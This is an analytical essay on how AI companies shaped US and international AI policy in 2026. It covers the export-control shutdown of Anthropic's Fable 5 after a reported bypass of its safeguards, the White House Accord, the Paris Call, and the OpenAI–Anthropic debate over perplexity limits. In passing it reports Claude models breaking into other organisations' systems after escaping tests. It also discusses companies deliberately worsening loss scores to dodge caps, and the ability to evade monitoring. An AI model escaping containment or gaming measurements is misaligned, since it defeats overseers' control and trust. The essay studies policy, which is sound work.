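The shorter period could matter to other countries, because an industry source had told Axios that the 90-day period might keep companies from giving models to allied governments for safety tests. Britain's AI Security Institute had that problem in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for American tests.

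Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it did almost nothing to protect Americans (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, CSIS interpreted the 30 days as an even lighter touch than the May draft. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute feared that the NSA director's discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

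### The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic

Ten days later the government did impose a licence on Anthropic, under a different legal power. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse for cyber-attacks.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. He did so that day, adding that the cyber abilities of other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies also called officials, according to *How Amazon and the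 White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The company did not, and at 5:21 that afternoon it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic needed a licence before it gave either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by about ten that evening it had switched both models off for everyone.

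The legal basis was new. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code, and three of its published opinions supported this. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to control remote use. The department also cited a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner everywhere. The Harvard Law Review essay mentions a possible defence, that access might leak technology because foreign companies can ask a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train their own. It still concludes that the legal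 backing was uncertain.

Anthropic also disputed the facts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the report, thought the government's response was far out of line with it. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion and chose the expert, but other laboratories could repeat its test. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the problem when it should have fixed it or paused access.

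Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. In the spring, Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration and could not tell whether it wanted to punish Anthropic or was simply extreme about security. Ball found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from using the best American models.

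### How the controls ended

The first talks failed, but on 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

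Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research. These terms gave officials much of what the voluntary order had only invited companies to offer. In return, Anthropic got its products back online and a chance to draft, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which could influence later rules. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and could not easily accept the risk that the government might switch off its models at any time.

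Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June, had told officials several times about the planned release, and had supported the order on testing, but for 18 days none of this protected it. A company's size and expertise are therefore poor guides to its influence when the president's advisers distrust it. OpenAI had a model almost as good as the first Mythos at cyber-attacks, but by Kahn's account the government examined its distribution less closely.

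The episode is weaker evidence that the government was independent of companies, because a company's complaint prompted it. The Amazon researchers had no government role, yet their report probably affected June's policy more than any member of the science council did. Without it, the controls would not have come on 12 June, though the NSA might have secured them later. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its financial interest was mostly in keeping Fable on sale. Jassy may simply have been worried, and it is unclear whether he expected such a harsh response.

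### How companies reach officials

Besides agenda-setting and advocacy, the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 mentioned channels of industry influence such as companies' control of information (9 interviews), officials' deference to people of high status (7) and influence over the media (7). These counts don't measure how often each channel worked.

The events of 2025 and 2026 fit several of these channels. The May calls were advocacy, but they may have worked mainly because of the callers' status, since a lobbyist with the same arguments could not have reached the president that morning. Amazon's report depended on information the government did not have. Trump's explanation for not signing reflected agenda-setting, since it repeated the argument about China that Sacks and others had made for months. Birhane and colleagues' newer study also found this kind of influence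 to be common.

Most of the evidence on the May and June decisions comes from unnamed officials and company sources, who may exaggerate how important their friends were or how much their enemies were to blame. The two texts of the executive order are the most reliable evidence.

On 4 October 2026, five days after the signing of the White House Accord on AI, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his new AI chief. Clayton will lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. He had previously been a lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal prosecutor and chairman of the investment firm Apollo, but had not made his career in AI. Clayton will probably depend more than Sacks did on other people's technical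 knowledge, including that of people from AI companies.

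## AI company leaders as signatories and authors of proposed rules

When executives telephoned Trump in May 2026, they were reacting to a rule that officials had written. That autumn, leaders of the same companies signed safety promises of their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about how to limit the abilities of future models. Nobody appoints a person who signs a pledge or publishes a proposal, so the rules on disclosure, recusal and waivers don't apply. The employer of a leader such as Sam Altman is well known, but it is harder to tell whether a promise binds the company that made it and which companies a proposed limit would hurt.

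### Unofficial talks with Chinese experts

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met in Geneva with people from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation known mostly for its work in the Middle East, convened the meetings, which the Financial Times revealed in January 2024. Google DeepMind did not attend but received a briefing. Public accounts don't make clear who paid for the meetings.

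The participants published no agreement. According to the newspaper, they discussed technical cooperation and some policy proposals that fed into the UN Security Council's meeting on AI that July and the Bletchley summit in November. One participant said that the American, British and Chinese governments knew about the talks. Governments therefore probably heard what the experts said, but nobody has traced any wording in a government text to the Geneva talks. The evidence for influence comes from participants, who had reason to think the talks were worthwhile.

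The companies had an interest in these talks because American safety rules would burden them less if Chinese developers accepted similar ones. The meetings gave them an early idea of whether that was likely.

Academics lead a second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two Tsinghua scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first one at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Zhang was president of the Chinese technology company Baidu until 2019. A non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, organises the dialogues. Billionaire investor Nicolas Berggruen's institute hosted the third, in Venice in 2024, but the rest of the funding is harder to trace.

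The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The signers were mostly academics, but they included Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google ten months earlier, and Zhang Peng, who ran the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites the Beijing meeting as evidence that scientists can keep talking while their governments are rivals. It also warns that politicians can co-opt or reframe expert findings and that some scientists have political biases. Western critics had raised similar concerns about Pugwash.

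In Venice, the scientists asked national authorities to agree on how to report AI incidents to one another. By September 2026, the press was reporting a proposal for the United States and China to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents. The proposals are similar, but governments have set up hotlines for dangerous incidents since the Cold War, so they may not have needed scientists to suggest one.

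### The White House Accord

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. On 29 September, six company leaders signed an accord with President Trump at the White House: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI belongs to SpaceX.

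Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should have under the accord:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds.
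3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that problems get fixed.

This closely resembles how publicly traded American companies have their accounts audited. But after the Enron scandal, Congress required a board committee to hire the auditor, limited what else the auditor could sell the company, and created a public body to inspect auditors. The accord has no equivalent of the last two. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026), companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings. An evaluator who wants next year's contract therefore has a conflict of interest, and a company can keep a bad report private.

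Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complained of a "giant loophole" in the accord's provisions on outside assessment. Desai (2026) acknowledges in *Schellman CEO* that her firm sells accredited assessments of this kind. She would gain from a rule that let only accredited firms do the work, but the weakness is real.

### Who wrote it and who could enforce it

News reports at the time didn't identify who drafted the accord. It was also titled "Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities", which is weak evidence that companies wrote it. The companies had certainly helped to settle the previous arrangement. In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House and came away with a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the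 framework and that smaller AI developers were unhappy.

The accord consists of promises by six companies, so it could not exist without their signatures, whoever drafted it. This put the signatories in a much stronger position than any adviser in the earlier cases. In 1958, James Fisk could recommend a detection network but could not promise to build one. The promises required little change from some signatories, though. OpenAI already had a safety committee on its board, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside evaluators.

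The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

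The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the administration's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and each company apparently writes its own minimum standards.

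The force has some ties to the industry. Scott Kupor, one of its three vice-chairs, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with large holdings in AI companies, before he joined the government. Another vice-chair, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a company that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one might face legal trouble. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to have adequate controls.

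The government also has informal power over the signatories. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days. After that, companies may not regard a White House deadline as entirely optional. But this kind of pressure depends on the president's mood and is more likely to fall on companies he dislikes than on those whose own controls are worst.

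### Is a promise now better than a treaty later?

The best argument for the accord is that it took effect without waiting for an international agreement. It leaves laws for later but commits the companies to act now. Treaties are slow to negotiate, and the chemical weapons talks took more than a decade to produce one. If the six companies keep to their schedule, each will have an outside auditor about three months after signing.

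The accord compares less favourably with a treaty in what it would achieve. An auditor hired by Meta can find faults at Meta, but can't do anything about a Chinese developer or an American company that did not sign. A treaty could cover both and send inspectors whom the company did not choose. The accord is still a reasonable first step, and the claim that it is better than waiting is probably correct. That claim would be wrong only if the accord made a stronger agreement less likely, for example because politicians could cite it as proof that the problem was already under control. Sacks's reaction suggests that some will. The accord could also help a treaty by giving negotiators working audits to copy, as the trial inspections of chemical plants did.

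The companies stood to gain public trust, and several said they wanted it. Zuckerberg said the agreement was meant to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy, and Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was raising private money. The promises could still have been sincere, since a company that wants investors' trust also has a reason to avoid another incident.

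### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four people from civil society organisations, including Bengio for LawZero. By the next day, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Government.nl list omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian one.

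| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and five or six smaller ones |
| Governments | United States | Six at first, nine a day later |
| Outside checks | An auditor for each company | Evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Deadlines | 31 December and 31 January, added later | None |
| Penalties | None | None |

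The United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. Google and Meta did not sign either, perhaps because they objected to the content or preferred not to sign something their own government had declined. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents.

The developers who signed in Paris firmly promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise goes further than the four layers of the accord. The text is much weaker on outside testing, which developers will support only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that already refuses outside testers could plausibly sign that without changing anything.

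The verbs also become weaker where the subject is awkward for some signatories. Mistral AI, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, including by stripping out the safeguards (called abliteration). Here the developers only "acknowledge the risk" and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models. The wording would suit these three companies, but several governments also favour open models, so it doesn't prove that the companies asked for it.

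In the Canadian version of the declaration, the participants agreed on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version and the French presidency's own, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), also include verification in the list. Nobody has said who added or removed the word. It made little practical difference, because the declaration creates no body to verify anything.

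Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration still has some value because the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to work on common ways of classifying incidents. Any later treaty would need this routine work.

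### What perplexity measures

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the kind of limit that both documents lacked. In his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asked AI companies to adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them.

Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage it has never seen and, at each point, notes the probability that the model gave to the word that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

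perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model gives every correct next word a probability of one quarter. Each 1/p is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among four equally likely words. The probabilities don't have to be equal. A model that gives half of the correct words a probability of one half, and the other half one eighth, also has a perplexity of 4, because the geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

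Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. *Pretraining loss* is the loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing them well.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity can't be below 1, so these figures are almost certainly losses. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2, and the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37 percent to 45 percent. Over the period of this seemingly small improvement, models went from fluent conversation to expert hacking and new results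 in mathematics.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Neither Pachocki's essay nor the later proposal included a first limit.

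Perplexity has advantages as a basis for a rule. It is a single number that a company can measure before it turns the model into a product. It is also better than the thresholds in existing laws such as the EU's AI Act, which count the computing operations used in training, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the testing organisation METR who considered perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

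### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan led the 2020 research that showed how predictably loss falls as models grow, so he is unlikely to undervalue it as a measure. He praised Pachocki for publishing data that companies rarely share, and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

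The first is that pretraining loss doesn't register what a model learns in the second stage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site, gives his examples, which are all OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score for overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

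A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong, which he thinks would cost almost nothing. Companies are tempted to make their models look better than they are on most tests, but under a ceiling they would want them to look worse, which is usually easier.

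Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies to spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or simulated training tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also written of "other measurements", so the two are closer than the headlines suggested.

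### Testing the two arguments

Vladimir Ivanov tested the first objection against outside data in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Ivanov compared open-weight models whose base models had the same perplexity and estimated how quickly they improved over time. They improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most.

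This result supports both sides. Kaplan is right that models would keep improving under a cap, but halving the speed would still be a large effect, probably larger than that of any rule now in force. The true effect could be smaller, because companies under a cap would move money and staff into the second stage. Ivanov himself is unsure that the estimate applies to closed models.

The objection about cheating is strong if each company checks its own compliance with a limit, but weaker if outsiders check it. A company that spoiled the score on purpose would probably need the help of engineers who knew the reason, and some of them might reveal it. Pachocki also wants companies to check each other's safety claims. But outsiders would need access to the raw model, one of a company's most valuable secrets, and everyone would need to use the same test passage. OpenAI measured its scores on its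 own unseen code, so Anthropic couldn't run the same test unless OpenAI gave it that code.

The test-ban talks faced a similar difficulty. In 1959, governments wanted to limit the size of bombs but could only measure how much the ground shook, and American and Soviet scientists disagreed about the formula linking the two. The link between a model's loss and its abilities is similarly uncertain, and it changes each time a company improves its second stage of training.

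### Who would gain from a limit on perplexity

A common cap hurts the companies that reach it first and helps those behind them. Smaller developers would gain time to catch up, as would Chinese companies if they stayed outside the agreement. Companies whose strength is in reinforcement learning would lose least. The effect on Nvidia is less clear because a cap might shrink the largest pretraining runs, but reinforcement learning also needs many chips.

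It is hard to tell whether either company's argument serves its interests. Pachocki's proposed limit would stop his own employer, OpenAI, first if it leads in pretraining, but would hold back its rivals if it is behind. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because the companies' published curves are presumably based on different text. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but a proposed limit without a number doesn't constrain any company until somebody sets the number.

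The simplest explanation is that Kaplan and Pachocki both mean what they wrote. Kaplan, as a founder, presumably owns a large stake in Anthropic, and a cynic would say he attacked a limit that threatened its next model. But Anthropic has put great effort into reinforcement learning, so a cap that ignored that stage might have suited it well. The limit he prefers, on how much AI speeds up AI research, could easily restrict Anthropic early, because its models are among the best at writing code. Each man also knows his own company's data best, which may explain why Pachocki saw the measure's strengths and Kaplan its gaps.

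A better criticism of both is that neither company has yet stopped at any such limit. Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, and OpenAI could adopt a ceiling alone. One reason to wait for others is competition. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law, which may be why Kaplan described the plan as one that companies could follow "individually". A government could remove this obstacle by setting the limit itself, but it would need people who understand loss curves, most of whom work for the companies concerned.

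### What a count of news stories can prove about capture

Critics of the industry might see the accord and the perplexity proposal as a friendlier form of regulatory capture, in which companies write mild rules before legislators write strict ones. The most systematic evidence on how AI companies influence policy comes from the 2026 study by Birhane and colleagues, which identified 249 cases of capture. The researchers used earlier research and media reports to list 27 patterns of corporate capture, some of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. They then searched for these patterns in 100 news articles from around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

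The narrative found most often was that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. Other patterns included lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and researchers, donations to politicians, and officials who owned shares in companies they regulated.

The study catalogues methods well, but its counts need careful interpretation. It has about two and a half cases per article, so many presumably come from the same story. Journalists report quarrels more readily than quiet meetings, so a count of articles probably misses arrangements like the August framework. The researchers looked for signs of capture by companies but did not compare them with what campaign groups or universities did at the same events. Each case also records an attempt or a circumstance rather than a change in policy. The researchers say in the University of Edinburgh's account that they "cannot draw a causal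 relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

The study predates the events of autumn 2026. Trump's preference for self-policing matches the study's most common story about regulation almost exactly, but Pachocki and Kaplan were asking for limits on their own products, which is close to the opposite. Their proposals could still be strategic, but counting articles can't show whether they were, since a sincere proposal would produce the same news story.

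Birhane and colleagues recommend independent audits of AI systems and binding rules for contacts between government and industry. The accord offers a voluntary version of the audits. A binding rule on contacts might have required the White House to publish the August framework, or at least to name the people who negotiated it.
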